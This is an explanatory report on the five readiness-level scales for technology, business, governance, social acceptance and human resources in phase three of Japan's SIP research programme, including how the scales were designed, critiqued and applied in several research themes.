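# Readiness levels in phase three of Japan's SIP: technology, business, governance, society and human resources

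## What is SIP, and why did its third phase measure more than technology?

Japan's Cabinet Office has run the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) since 2014. SIP funds research in fields where no ministry can act alone, such as disaster response, health data and plastics recycling. Its stated aim is deployment (*shakai jisso*), meaning the use of research results in society. For the third phase, which began in fiscal 2023, the Cabinet Office asked those running the research themes to plan and track their work on five scales. Engineers already knew the scale for technology. The other four cover business, governance, social acceptance and human resources, and together the five are called XRL, for "X Readiness Level".

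### Who runs the programme

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation runs SIP. The Prime Minister chairs the council, and its members include ministers, academics and industrialists. The OECD, in *The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)* (2020), counted SIP among the very few programmes in the world that a high-level advisory council both manages and funds. The money comes from a 4% cut in all ministries' science budgets.

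The Cabinet Office's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム第３期（SIP第３期）について* (2023), an overview from the start of phase three, covers the history of the phases. Its *令和8年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2026), the plan for fiscal 2026, lists the latest allocations.

| Phase | Fiscal years | Themes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2014–2018 | 11 | 32.5 billion yen a year for four years, then 28 billion |
| Two | 2018–2022 | 12 | 32.5 billion yen in the first year, then 28 billion a year |
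| Three | 2023–2027 | 14 at the start, 13 in fiscal 2026 | 28 billion yen in the draft budget for 2023; 30.4 billion for the themes in 2026 |

Phases one and two overlap because industry pressed for an early start to phase two to avoid a gap. The theme missing from the 2026 list dealt with turning new materials into businesses. SIP's evaluation committee credited that theme, in the mid-term evaluation *ＳＩＰ第３期課題中間評価／令和８年度予算配分について* (2026), with producing results within three years and now standing on its own, which probably explains its absence. The remaining themes have very different budgets. In fiscal 2026, the ocean security theme receives 7 billion yen, while the theme on learning and working after the pandemic receives about 1 billion.

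Management has three layers. The Governing Board, made up of the council's expert members, is at the top. It sets the programme's rules, chooses its themes and budgets, and approves evaluations. Each theme has a programme director under the board, who writes the strategy, divides the money and picks the research topics with support from Cabinet Office staff. The OECD traced the director's post partly to DARPA, the American defence research agency. Directors come from universities and companies. Ryozo Nagai, president of Jichi Medical University, leads the health care theme, and Yoshiyuki Sankai, who heads the robot maker Cyberdyne, leads the theme on robots that work with people.

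Research promotion agencies, which are public bodies such as the Japan Science and Technology Agency, manage the projects. They write specifications, select research leaders, follow progress and organise peer review. SIP's rules used to call them "management agencies". The Cabinet Office changed the name in March 2022 because the old one suggested that they only looked after the budget, according to its interim review of the redesign, *次期SIPの制度設計等に係る検討結果の中間整理について* (2022).

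### What a technology scale leaves out

A Technology Readiness Level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 that shows how far a technology has progressed from a basic principle to routine use. NASA devised the scale, defining the levels in 1974 and publishing them in 1989, according to *Navigating AI Readiness* (2019), a set of slides from the Austrian software company Ontec. Imperial College London's *Technology Readiness Levels* defines level 7 as the demonstration of a prototype in an operational environment and level 9 as a technology proven in successful missions.

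The TRL scale suits a space agency well because a spacecraft part has one customer, who ordered it, and doesn't need the consent of neighbours. A driverless bus, an example the Cabinet Office used in its 2023 overview, could rate high on the scale and still not be ready for service. Somebody also has to change the traffic laws, find a business model that covers the costs, win residents' support and train people to monitor the vehicles remotely.

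By 2021 SIP had produced results, but many participants were unhappy with it. That October, officials collected complaints from directors, ministries, agencies, industry and the Cabinet Office's own staff in the Cabinet Office's *次期SIPに向けた制度・運用面での論点整理について* (2021). They warned that SIP would lose the cooperation it depended on unless it dealt with the problems. One complaint was that nobody had properly defined deployment, so each party understood it differently. Another was that the projects' ties to the ministries that would have to write the rules or buy the product were too weak. A month later, in *次期戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（次期SIP）の課題設定に向けて* (2021), a framework paper for the next phase, the Cabinet Office admitted that projects had ended at the demonstration stage because there was no mechanism to carry them further.

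It eventually reduced all this to three faults, with a remedy for each, in *SIP第3期の社会実装に向けた戦略の作成及び社会実装に係る指標の活用について* (2023), the guidance on the five scales.

- In phases one and two, nobody had worked out from an early stage a strategy that went beyond technology. The Cabinet Office now asked each theme to draft one from five viewpoints: technology, business, rules, social acceptance and people. The theme had to list everything that deployment would need, whether or not SIP was going to do it, and only then choose SIP's share.
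- Even the people inside the projects had no clear, common definition of the deployment they were working towards. The remedy was communication: researchers and everyone else with a part in deployment were to agree on the target.
- News of progress did not travel properly, so that outsiders could not give the right support. Here the remedy was measurement, with all parties using the same readiness levels.

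These are an administration's findings about itself, and the Cabinet Office's guidance includes no figures for them, such as a count of second-phase projects that stalled for lack of a law, a customer or trained staff. The breadth of the complaints makes the diagnosis believable, but it doesn't show how much the faults reduced deployment.

### From one scale to five

The Governing Board took the first step on 25 November 2021, when it accepted the Cabinet Office's *次期SIPの制度設計の方向性について* (2021). In response to the complaint about definitions, the paper set a target of about level 7 for SIP's work on both TRL and a second scale, the Business Readiness Level (BRL), which runs from a suspected customer problem to stable growth. At that level, it should be possible to foresee a business and its costs, and a private company's business division should be ready to take over the work.

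The framework paper of the same day illustrated the idea with self-driving vehicles. Academic research might get as far as test runs on an institute's grounds and a proposal for a service. By the end of SIP, a named town should have a paid driverless service for its residents, still using experimental vehicles. The final outcome, about five years after SIP, would be services using commercially sold vehicles at a number of sites across the country. Companies would be responsible for achieving it, with ministries helping through rules, procurement and standards. Deployment could now be divided into stages, with SIP responsible for one that had a defined end point.

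The number 7 has remained in use, but its meaning has since changed. In November 2021, TRL 7 meant tests with top users and BRL 7 meant a regular loop of customer feedback. In the 2023 guidance, TRL 7 means a production plan and BRL 7 means a business plan, so readers comparing documents from the two years have to check which definitions apply.

How to use the business scale was still undecided, and the list of scales grew during 2022. In May, the Cabinet Office's *次期戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）のPD候補の選定について* (2022) named four scales under study, for technology, business, social acceptance and governance, followed by an "etc." The list did not mention human resources. A few days later, on 1 June, a subcommittee on deployment indicators held its first meeting, chaired by Morimitsu Kurino, a professor of economics at Keio University. It met again on 2 August and 7 December 2022 and on 15 February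 2023. The other members were professors from Osaka and Tokyo, managers from Sony and NEC, a business journalist and an official from the think tank of Keidanren, the business federation. No member came from a regulator or a consumer group, although two of the new scales concern regulation and public consent.

Version 1.0 of the guidance appeared on 16 September 2022, while the themes' plans were still taking shape. Candidate directors were running feasibility studies on 15 candidate themes. The Cabinet Office had invited outside ideas for these themes early in the year and received 971 submissions, including 384 from universities and 292 from companies. In December, its interim review reported that the candidate directors broadly accepted the value of the five viewpoints and the levels but were still experimenting with definitions and uses to fit their own themes. Version 2.0 followed on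 15 February 2023, with more explanation and a revision of the human resources scale by Kurino. The Governing Board had settled on 14 themes and their draft plans three weeks earlier, and the final plans came on 16 March.

### Where the scales came from

The Cabinet Office based two of the five scales on earlier work. For TRL it adapted NASA's definitions. For BRL it drew on *The Business Readiness Levels*, a 2019 paper by Richie Ramsden and Mohaimin Chowdhury, and on a report from Access2EIC, a European project connected with the European Innovation Council. The other three scales, for governance (GRL), social acceptance (SRL) and human resources (HRL), were proposals from the Keio laboratory headed by Kurino, who also chaired the subcommittee. The guidance credits no other source for them. These three had no record of earlier use, so their value was still unproven when the themes began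 to plan with them.

The general idea of adding scales to TRL was older. According to Ontec's slides, a scale for market readiness dates to 2011 and a broader framework for managing innovations to 2015. Ontec reported a 30% higher chance of success after tests on 57 start-ups and 26 high-tech products, but this figure deserves some caution because the company sells software for the framework. KTH, the Swedish technical university, rates ventures on funding, customers, business model and intellectual property as well as technology. These tools mainly cover a company and its market, while SIP's additions also cover lawmakers and people who will never buy the product.

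The Cabinet Office acknowledged that business scales often cover rules, acceptance and staff, since no business succeeds without them. For example, the BRL of November 2021 included team building at level 3 and lobbying for laws and international standards at level 9. Neither was in the 2023 version. The Cabinet Office justified having separate scales for these areas by pointing to SIP's ambition, which is not only to launch products but also to move society towards "Society 5.0", the government's name for the future it wants.

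### Why five viewpoints

That ambition rests on a theory of how technologies replace one another, the multi-level perspective, for which the Cabinet Office cited a 2002 article by Frank Geels in *Research Policy*. The theory has three levels. Niches are protected spaces in which people try out innovations; in energy, the framework paper listed heat pumps, storage batteries and electric cars. The regime around them is the knowledge, habits, rules, infrastructure and industrial structure that keep existing technology in place. The landscape above both consists of population trends, the world economy and international relations, which change slowly and which nobody in the regime controls. When the landscape shifts, it puts pressure on the regime and opens a window of opportunity for an innovation from a niche to break in.

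SIP funds research in the niche, but the outcome depends mostly on the regime. The Cabinet Office concluded that work on the regime had to run in parallel with the research.

The theory is a good reason to look beyond technology, but it does not determine how many viewpoints to use. The Cabinet Office chose five after surveying the literature and consulting experts, citing the United Nations' *Global Sustainable Development Report 2019* on pathways to transformation. It called the five indispensable only "at present". Other divisions were possible. For instance, infrastructure is part of Geels's regime but has no scale of its own in SIP. Under the guidance, GRL covers the rules for infrastructure, while the physical part is divided among TRL, BRL and SRL according to purpose.

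The most instructive case in the guidance is Japan's feed-in tariff for renewable electricity, which guaranteed generators a fixed price. This removed much of the business risk, so companies rushed in, especially with solar power, and the share of renewables rose. But the tariff had two side effects. Because the price did not vary with the market, generators had no reason to match their output to demand, and the strain on the grid grew. Projects also kept the price set on the day of their approval, so developers could earn more by getting approved early, while the price was high, and waiting for solar panels to get cheaper. Many did, and approved but idle projects piled up. From fiscal 2022 the government moved to a premium on top of the market price, so that generators earn more by selling at peak hours, for instance from a battery.

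The panels were never faulty. The design of a rule first sped up deployment and then distorted it. An economist could have questioned the incentives before the tariff began, and GRL includes such a check at an early level. The case shows that rules can decide an outcome, but because it was chosen with hindsight, it doesn't show that a readiness scale would have caught the flaw in time.

### A shared language

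The Cabinet Office presented XRL to the themes as a "common language" for groups that see different parts of a project. It said that ministries and industry could not follow a theme's progress and so gave advice too late, that directors struggled to convey a complicated strategy to everyone, and that researchers cared about their own topic and had little sense of the whole. With five readiness levels on a common roadmap, a ministry should be able to see when its help is due, a director where the bottleneck lies, and a researcher what the work is for. The levels are meant to support conversations between these groups, so under the guidance nobody should treat a level as a commitment.

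Takaya and Kurino (2023), who were both close to the design, gave their own account of it in *SIP第3期における社会実装指標（XRL)の実装* soon after phase three began. Toru Takaya works at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, which had a Cabinet Office contract to help redesign SIP. They placed the exit from public funding at the planning stage, which is level 7 on the scales for technology and business and level 6 on the other three. At that point the researchers hand the result over to whoever will deploy it. Many universities and companies take part in a programme like SIP, and it is hard to give them all the same understanding of what deployment needs. Takaya and Kurino thought that building the scales into the template for the plans had already been an effective way to share the five viewpoints among these participants.

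## What do the levels on the five scales mean?

All five scales follow the same path from an idea to everyday use. The Cabinet Office modelled this path on technology readiness levels (TRL), which private companies also use, and made it general enough to apply to laws and training courses as well as machines. The path starts with a core idea and a study of the present situation, followed by a hypothesis that is tested in up to four steps. If the hypothesis holds, the next steps are to plan the scaling up in detail and carry it out. Finally, the result spreads through society.

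Each of the four test steps is closer to real life than the one before. In a proof of concept, the team checks its hypothesis by substitute means, such as interviews or simulations, before using the real technology. An initial test tries a minimal version under ideal conditions. An intermediate test moves to the conditions of expected use, and is needed only if there is a large gap between the initial test and the demonstration. In the demonstration, the finished version goes to what the Cabinet Office calls the initial deployment community, which means everyone who gains or loses from the result in the place where it is first used, including residents and local government.

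Each level describes a state rather than a task. For example, a business plan exists, or a community accepts a product. The Cabinet Office chose this form because it wanted the themes to start from a picture of the future and work backwards.

### The handover

SIP normally ends at the detailed plan for scaling up. The Cabinet Office considered this stage especially important and called it the "baton zone", a term from relay racing. The researchers and the people who will deploy the result first check it together, then judge whether it is good enough to start scaling up. The new owners take over only after that. A theme can also leave SIP at another stage by passing its result to a different project.

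A result that reaches the handover has worked for its first users in at least one place, but wider use is still only planned.

### The levels side by side

The table arranges the levels by stage, with the number of each level in front.

| Stage | TRL | BRL | GRL | SRL | HRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core idea | 1: a scientific principle | 1: a possible problem, customer and solution | 1: the type of product and the reach of its effects | 1: the social aim, with gains and costs for everyone | 1: the skills of the core experts |
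| Hypothesis | 2: a concept, a use and a value for users | 2: a business model with returns and costs | 2: the properties that the rules must have | 2: measures to raise understanding and tolerance | 2: all the skills the business needs, a team and a training approach |
| Proof of concept | 3: experiments or simulations show feasibility | 3: customers find the model promising on paper | 3: a check of existing rules against those properties | 3: interviews or surveys support the measures | 3: simulations or real work test the skills and the team |
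| Initial test | 4: components work in the laboratory | 4: customers find a limited prototype useful | 4: a design for new or changed rules | 4: a design for trial sessions and briefings | 4: the team reviews its approach in initial tests and adds people |
| Intermediate test | 5: components work in simulated operation | 5: the model holds for a design based on customer feedback | none | none | none |
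| Demonstration | 6: the whole system works in real operation | 6: the first customers are satisfied and the model works | 5: trials identify suitable rules | 5: the first community accepts the gains and costs | 5: the team reviews its approach in the demonstration and adds people |
| Plan for scaling up | 7: a production plan | 7: a business plan | 6: a plan for introducing the rules | 6: a plan for wider acceptance | 6: a plan for numbers, training and placement |
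| Scaling up | 8: supply meets early demand | 8: feedback improves the product, with good prospects of new customers | 7: the rules take effect in stages, with reviews based on data | 7: acceptance spreads as communities adapt the product | 7: training and job openings expand |
| Spread | 9: stable supply for all customers | 9: a well-known product and healthy growth | 8: the rules and checks on them work across society | 8: lasting use at the target scale | 8: society trains and employs the people it needs |

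The same number can mark different stages on different scales. GRL, SRL and HRL have no intermediate test, so from the demonstration onwards their stages are numbered one lower than those of TRL and BRL, and the handover comes at 6 instead of 7. A theme at 7 on all five scales would have only plans for its factory and business, but its new rules would already be in force. An average of the five numbers would therefore mean very little.

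The GRL entries at levels 3 and 4 fit their rows only loosely, because the Cabinet Office's diagram includes neither a proof of concept nor an initial test for GRL. The team examines the old rules at level 3, designs new ones at level 4 and runs the first trial at level 5.

Readers who know TRL from elsewhere can also misread SIP's version. On SIP's scale, a complete system has to work in real operation by level 6, while Imperial College London's scale calls for a prototype demonstration in such conditions at level 7.

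### What sets the newer scales apart

BRL concerns customers, and a team can run its tests before the technology is ready. At level 3, the team can show customers sketches. At level 4, the prototype may still rely partly on old technology, because the aim is to find out whether anyone wants the result. A project can thus learn early if nobody would pay for a solution to the problem it is working on.

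GRL covers the law, safety and international standards, as well as the rules of trade, such as how sellers and customers find each other, how an auction sets a price or how a supply chain works. At level 2, the team decides what good rules should achieve for efficiency, fairness and incentives. The solution at level 4 can be a new law, a ministry's reinterpretation of an old one or a standard that an industry agrees on. The trials at level 5 test the rules themselves, for instance in a field experiment or a simulation.

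If a team finds at GRL 3 that the existing rules are good enough, it skips the remaining levels and counts as having reached GRL 8. This is sensible, because teams shouldn't have to create unnecessary regulations to advance. But it means that GRL 8 can indicate either that a new system of rules is working across society or that a review found no need to change the existing rules.

The Cabinet Office's example of a technology helped by rules is the "support car", which has safety functions such as automatic emergency braking. Between 2019 and 2020, more drivers heard of these functions, but the number of users did not grow much and few people understood them well. The government offered subsidies of 20,000 to 100,000 yen per car, with a total budget of 109.8 billion yen. It also made emergency braking compulsory on new cars, following an international standard, and created a driving licence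 limited to support cars, aimed mainly at older people. The guidance includes no figures for the effect of these measures on sales.

SRL covers people who will never be customers, such as residents who share the road with a driverless bus but don't ride it. At level 1, the team has to consider everyone's gains and losses, financial and otherwise, including questions of ethics and fairness. The Cabinet Office illustrated the need for this with genetically modified food. Farmers planted more of it every year, while acceptance fell in Japan, the United States and Europe amid a vague unease. The Cabinet Office concluded that people need accurate information about benefits and risks, and a say in the decision.

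From level 2 onwards, SRL mostly covers measures to make people understand the benefits and tolerate the drawbacks. If a measure fails, the team tries another. No level describes a community that understands the drawbacks and still refuses the product, although communities may reshape it once scaling begins at level 7.

HRL concerns the supply of people, whom a theme can train or recruit from outside. Takaya and Kurino explained that the scale is meant to prevent a lack of staff from delaying deployment, or from leading to Japanese technology being deployed abroad and Japan having to import it. The scale covers experts in the core technology and people who know the place of deployment well, such as front-line staff and their trainers. Its weak point is the step from level 4 to level 5. The two definitions differ only in that one mentions an initial test and the other a demonstration, so which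 level applies depends entirely on which test the project is running.

### The driverless transport example

The Cabinet Office illustrated how to use the scales with an example, a five-year roadmap for driverless transport. The goal was to have services in 40 places by about fiscal 2025 and widespread use by about 2030. The vehicles would need no driver under set conditions, which is Level 4 on the car industry's automation scale, not an XRL level.

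The goal and most of the activities came from the Panel on Business Strategies for Automated Driving (2022), which the economy and transport ministries host. The panel planned trials on a confined route in Eiheiji, on a bus rapid transit line in Hitachi, and in Kashiwa-no-ha, where vehicles would work with roadside equipment. The Cabinet Office added readiness levels, which the panel's roadmap did not have, and gave human resources its own row.

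| Scale | Activities on the way and their levels | Level by about fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Vehicles, remote monitoring and communications for confined routes (3–5); vehicles for routes with junctions and other road users (4–6); service trials | 7 |
| BRL | Work on the business model and on public support for early adopters (2–5); support in operation (6) | 7 |
| GRL | Division of roles between vehicles and roadside equipment, with technical requirements (2–4); installation and trials of the equipment (5) | 6 |
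| SRL | Safety guidelines, methods for winning local consent and the roles of monitoring staff (1–3); procedures for consent, then publicity (4–5) | 6 |
| HRL | Courses in software and cybersecurity, certification of skills and a recruitment plan (6–7) | 8 |

The final levels for technology, business, governance and acceptance all represent the same stage, the plan for scaling up, though the numbers differ. Forty working services would therefore bring the project only to the handover, because its target scale is the whole country.

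The Cabinet Office's example includes a diagram linking activities to results, in which SIP's two goals are a training curriculum and a prototype of the driving system. Other activities, such as bringing vehicles to market, installing roadside equipment and running publicity campaigns, fall outside SIP.

The human resources row is hard to reconcile with the definitions. It starts at level 6, which requires a plan based on known skills and numbers of people, while the acceptance row still includes research into what remote monitors and on-board safety staff should do. The human resources row ends at level 8, with society as a whole producing the necessary people, about five years before the services are due to become widespread. Existing training courses may explain the high starting level, but the Cabinet Office gave no reason for it.

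In the Japanese original, the example mistakenly lists one technology activity as an expansion to "BRL", which readers could confuse with the business scale. The panel's roadmap has "BRT", for bus rapid transit. The same activity runs from TRL 3 to 6 instead of 4 to 6 in Cabinet Office slides for a meeting in March 2023, so the levels were not fixed measurements.

Japan has fallen well short of the 40 places. According to the Digital Society Promotion Council's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), a government plan, more than 60 places held trials of automated buses, trucks or cars in fiscal 2025, but by May 2026 the authorities had issued only 12 permits for driverless operation, two of them for the same city. Most trials were short or covered a small area. In 13 areas the government selected for early commercial services, many vehicles needed a human to take over at difficult spots, such as station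 forecourts and right turns. Mobile signals were weak on parts of some routes, and in many areas services cost more than buses with drivers. The roadmap was an illustration and not a phase three theme, so the shortfall does not test XRL, but it does show that there were obstacles in technology, infrastructure and business at once, as one would expect from the five viewpoints.

### How the scales affect one another

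Progress on one scale can undo progress on another, as can events outside the project. The Cabinet Office gave the example of a change in international affairs that lowers public acceptance. The theme might then have to reconsider its technology or the rules around it.

Blue hydrogen, another of its examples, shows how this can happen. Producers make it from fossil fuels and capture much of the carbon dioxide. Europe and the United States were tightening their definitions of clean hydrogen, with proposed or existing thresholds requiring emissions cuts of 70% or 80%. Hydrogen that misses the threshold has trouble attracting investment, even though the production process is no worse than before. On SIP's scales, a project making such hydrogen might keep its TRL but would have to rework its rules and business model.

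The scales also overlap in practice, which worried some users. The Cabinet Office answered that one activity can raise several levels, but each scale has its own goal. Standardisation, for example, can matter to all five. Work on a standard would naturally count towards BRL if the aim is to compete better, and towards SRL if the aim is to reassure the public. The people running a theme should therefore ask what state they want to reach and treat the standard as a means.

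Under the guidance, GRL covers the rules for physical infrastructure but not the infrastructure itself. However, the Cabinet Office's own driverless example includes the installation of roadside equipment in GRL, so the scale's scope could easily have varied between themes.

### What the experts objected to

On 29 September 2022, about two weeks after version 1.0 of the guidance, the Cabinet Office reported comments from experts and agencies on the design of the new phase. The commenters broadly supported the design but were more critical of individual scales. One suggested that everyone involved should regard the approach as immature and let it develop over the five years. The revision history of version 2.0 does not link any change to a comment, so text that addresses an objection may not have been added because of it.

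One criticism of GRL was that it assumed steady, linear progress, whereas reconciling rules and running social experiments takes a lot of trial and error. In version 2.0, levels do not always rise in order and can fall when a test sends the team back to its hypothesis. At GRL 5, teams repeat their trials until they find rules that work. The Cabinet Office had already stressed trial and error for all the scales in slides from the same September. Takaya and Kurino later said that this emphasis was meant to prevent the impression of one-way progress. Even so, the GRL levels include little about getting several ministries to agree, which is the slow part.

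For HRL, the experts wanted some mention of people who can see the whole picture, because Japan has too few of them. Version 2.0 comes close at level 2, where the team should include people who support the project's purpose and know the skills and the business area well. The notes add that team members should share information about the aim and progress of the work. Sharing this information spreads an overall view across the team, but no level requires a person who can see the whole picture.

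Version 2.0 does not directly reflect the request to include community trust in SRL. The community is central to the scale, but the definitions refer to understanding gains and tolerating costs, and do not use the word "trust". Trust is different, because residents may understand exactly what a driverless bus offers and still doubt that its operator would report a fault.

The experts also asked for wording that industry could use easily. Version 2.0 has a glossary of 16 terms and answers to ten questions, and it offers themes a discussion with the designers. Two weeks after its release, on 1 March 2023, the government's expert panel on evaluation discussed the scales. One member, Haseyama, found it hard to imagine concrete indicators from the definitions alone. The slide had only a one-sentence definition of each scale, so the comment was not about the full tables. But Kenji Ueki, the official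 in charge of SIP, conceded that the scales other than technology were harder to make specific, because they depend on a clear picture of the future society. In July 2026, *SIP 第 3 期における XRL 活用の拡張* (EY Strategy and Consulting, 2026) still described the Cabinet Office's definitions as highly abstract, which was why the smart energy theme had rewritten them.

Some experts worried that targets might constrain the themes too much, since work such as training has to continue after SIP. At the March meeting, Tanaka of Canon thought five years was rather short for gaining acceptance and developing people. Ueki replied that BRIDGE, a related Cabinet Office programme, could continue work on rules and wider use after SIP's funding ended.

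## How did the fourteen themes write the scales into their plans?

Each theme has one document that combines its deployment strategy and research plan. The Cabinet Office asked the programme directors to build the five scales into this document, working backwards from the society they hoped to bring about.

The directors first listed the actions that this future would require under each of the five viewpoints. The Cabinet Office suggested using a logic tree, a diagram that links actions to their results, as in its driverless transport example. Next, the directors compared the list with what ministries, companies and universities were already doing and with SIP's own entry requirements, and chose the actions that SIP would fund. If the country needed an action that didn't qualify for SIP, they were to consider other schemes, such as BRIDGE. They then set targets, normally for a whole sub-theme,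 because meeting the goals of single research topics would not be enough if the theme's mission failed. Finally, they drew up a roadmap with separate rows for the five viewpoints. It had to show which actions belonged to SIP and which to others, with readiness levels marked alongside.

Themes had a good deal of freedom in how they used the scales. If a scale didn't suit a theme, the theme's director could revise the definitions after consulting the Cabinet Office. The number of test steps was also flexible, and a theme could set levels for each sub-theme or research topic instead of one set for everything. The scales have 42 levels between them, but the Cabinet Office planned only about one discussion per candidate theme with the scales' designers.

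The themes had so much freedom that the same level could mean different things from one theme to another. The Cabinet Office accepted this because it wanted the levels to track progress within each theme, and it told users not to use them to compare themes.

### How often the plans mention the scales

The only overview of all 14 plans is a count by Takaya and Kurino, who searched each plan's text for the names of the scales.

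| Mentions per plan | TRL | BRL | GRL | SRL | HRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 113 | 85 | 48 | 39 | 44 |
| Mean | 38 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Technology still came first in the plans. The average plan mentioned the readiness levels 99 times, and 62 of those mentions were of TRL or BRL. GRL and HRL were each missing from the text of at least one plan.

Takaya and Kurino attributed the wide spread in counts to where planners had put the levels. Some plans gave levels only for the theme's single mission, while others gave them for several theme-wide targets. Plans that gave levels for every research topic, roughly 10 to 30 per theme, had the highest counts. The count therefore depends heavily on how finely the planners divided the work.

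It also leaves out images. This is a serious gap because the Cabinet Office had asked for the levels on the roadmap, which is usually a diagram, so a plan with a detailed roadmap could score close to zero. Takaya and Kurino pointed out that plans could also discuss topics such as rules without naming GRL. They warned that more mentions were not necessarily better, and that the themes' fields differed too much for a uniform comparison.

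Even so, they concluded that the scales had taken hold in all 14 themes. The count shows only that the planners wrote the scales down, not whether anyone consulted a level when making a decision. Both authors had helped develop the scales, so they had a stake in the result, although they used public documents and wrote the paper separately from the Mitsubishi Research Institute's contract work.

### The virtual economy theme

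The virtual economy theme shows what the levels look like in a full plan. It develops links between virtual and physical spaces, such as devices that transmit touch and digital models of cities. Its mission is a domestic market of 1.6 trillion yen in 2033, of which the planners credited 700 billion to the theme itself. In the plan that the Cabinet Office published in June 2023, they set these levels:

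| Scale | Start | Target in the text | Last level on the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| BRL | 2–4 | 8 | 7 |
| GRL | 1–4 | 6 | 5 |
| SRL | 1–5 | 7 | 6 |
| HRL | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The targets for technology and rules are at the usual level for handover from SIP, while those for business, acceptance and people are one level higher. But the roadmap ends one level below the target on every scale. Timing explains the gap for training, where the planners aimed for HRL 6 by fiscal 2027 and expected HRL 7 only after SIP, once schools and start-ups were using the new curriculum regularly. Timing doesn't explain the gap for rules, because the planners wanted GRL 6 by fiscal 2027 and the roadmap has only GRL 5 in that year.

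The planners kept 32 of the 42 standard definitions and made mostly small changes to the other ten. Two changes matter more. At TRL 7, the standard scale requires a production plan, but this theme requires the ability to supply a product for limited use, which is closer to the standard level 8. At SRL 3 to 5, the planners replaced the "initial deployment community" with people who take part in the first uses. Unlike the original term, this could exclude a passer-by whom a city's sensors record, although the planners wrote that their SRL covered society as a whole.

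They also attached indicators to the levels and gave some of them values for the third-year stage gate:

- for TRL, ten technologies built into services, five examples of use and two trial sites;
- for BRL, three new services;
- for SRL, average user satisfaction of at least 3 out of 5;
- for HRL, 100 participants in training.

The planners set the other values only after they had chosen the research teams, and none of the early values concerned GRL. The SRL indicator fits its scale poorly because it leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product.

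The levels for individual research topics look less carefully considered. For a topic on proprioception, the sense of one's own position, movement and effort, planners expected human resources to rise from HRL 6 to 8, while the theme as a whole starts at HRL 1 and aims for 7. Their wording about certifying skills and opening cybersecurity courses closely follows the Cabinet Office's driverless transport example, which has the same levels as the topic. They probably adapted the example without reconsidering the numbers.

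Another topic, on haptics (the technology of touch), has 15 separate TRL ranges. One of them, from 3 to 5, is for a study of the monetary value of touch information, which seems to belong on the business scale. For motion sensing, the goal is TRL 6 but the target for the final year is TRL 5. The planners expected to revise these early plans as work progressed, but anyone using the levels as a common language would first have had to ask which of the two numbers applied.

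### Medical AI in the health care theme

Researchers in the health care theme are building "medical digital twins", models based on hospital records and people's own health records. The National Center for Global Health and Medicine, which manages the research, drew on the theme's plan in its June 2023 call for proposals. In general, technology was to advance from TRL 4 to 7 and business from BRL 3 or 4 to 7.

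| Work on AI | Planned levels |
|---|---|
| Language models for medical records | TRL 5 by the end of fiscal 2025, on sample or mock records; TRL 7 by the end of fiscal 2027 |
| Automatic extraction of structured facts from medical texts | TRL 5 by fiscal 2026; TRL 6–7 by the end of fiscal 2027 |
| Prediction of sudden cardiac death | TRL 3–4 for the model in fiscal 2023–2024; TRL 5–6 for a smartphone version in fiscal 2024–2025 |
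| A monitoring service for patients at risk of sudden death | BRL 3 in fiscal 2023–2024; BRL 5 in 2025; BRL 6 in 2026–2027 |
| Monitoring AI to help nurses prevent falls, bedsores and medication errors | BRL 6–7 by the end of fiscal 2025; BRL 7–8 by the end of fiscal 2027 |

The work on sudden death shows why a product may need both the technology and business scales, because a model that warns of danger could work well and still have no one to pay for the response. The researchers were to enrol 1,000 high-risk patients, 200 a year, and follow them for up to five years. The model would combine heart readings, blood pressure and symptoms from daily life with hospital data, and would run on the patient's own device. Meanwhile, the theme would look for a business model with a security company that already offered a monitoring service.

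Business levels have a looser meaning here than in the standard definitions. In the call, a product at BRL 6 or 7 is partly commercialised, but the standard BRL 7 requires only a business plan. For the nurses' monitoring AI, BRL 7–8 means use at more than 4,000 nursing and care sites. The AI topics' written targets include no levels for rules, acceptance or people, even though patients and doctors would have to trust a warning of sudden death before acting on it.

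The levels also served as a test at the theme's third-year review. Technology topics were to show they had reached TRL 5 and business topics BRL 5, and work with no clear route to market would be considered for closure or sale. This is close to the kind of commitment the Cabinet Office had warned against in its guidance.

After the levels were set in 2023, the director changed the plan in response to generative AI. In October 2024, he added topics on large language models for standardising medical information and on a medical model that handles several types of data. In May 2026, he combined parts of two topics into a new one on developing a Japanese medical language model trained on many Japanese patients' cases.

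### How the smart energy theme rewrote the scales

Among the themes with a published account, smart energy adapted the scales the most. According to EY, it replaced the abstract standard definitions with its own version in four steps.

The first was to redefine the levels for both the sub-themes and the research topics within them. EY's example is BRL 3. In the Cabinet Office's version, a team has tested its business model and found that customers consider it promising. The smart energy version breaks this down into four questions:

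- Who will provide the product or service?
- Who are the customers, and what will they get?
- How will the business earn money?
- What supply chain will it need?

The new version of BRL 3 tests the structure of the whole business as well as value for the customer. A team might find willing customers for a battery control service but have no company to run it. The team could miss that problem under the standard BRL 3 but would find it early under the new version.

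The second step was to attach measurable indicators. EY worried that raising the levels could become an end in itself, so the theme separated outputs, such as technical performance or a business model, from outcomes, such as lower emissions or a larger market. The main outcome indicator is the reduction in carbon dioxide. Because research topics contribute to it in different ways, the theme sorts them with a formula:

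CO2 reduction effect = service supply efficiency × energy efficiency × share of renewable energy used

A sensor that directs air only to occupied areas improves the first factor. More efficient equipment improves the second, and a switch to renewable electricity improves the third. Each topic's indicator depends on which factor the topic affects.

The formula is useful for sorting, but it would mislead anyone who used it to calculate savings. Suppose a building emits 100 tonnes a year. Sensors cut its energy use by 20%, new equipment cuts the rest by 25%, and half of the remaining electricity becomes carbon-free. Multiplying by the share of emissions left after each measure gives 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30 tonnes. With the sensors in place, the new equipment saves 20 tonnes if the electricity is as carbon-intensive as before, but only 10 if half of it is already carbon-free. Efficiency therefore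 saves less carbon as the share of renewables grows, whereas the formula taken literally implies the opposite.

Some topics reduce emissions only indirectly, for example by finding better ways to operate equipment. For these, the theme measures how accurately a simulation predicts results. This is practical, but accuracy is technical performance, which EY classed as an output, so the link to a change in society is weakest in these topics.

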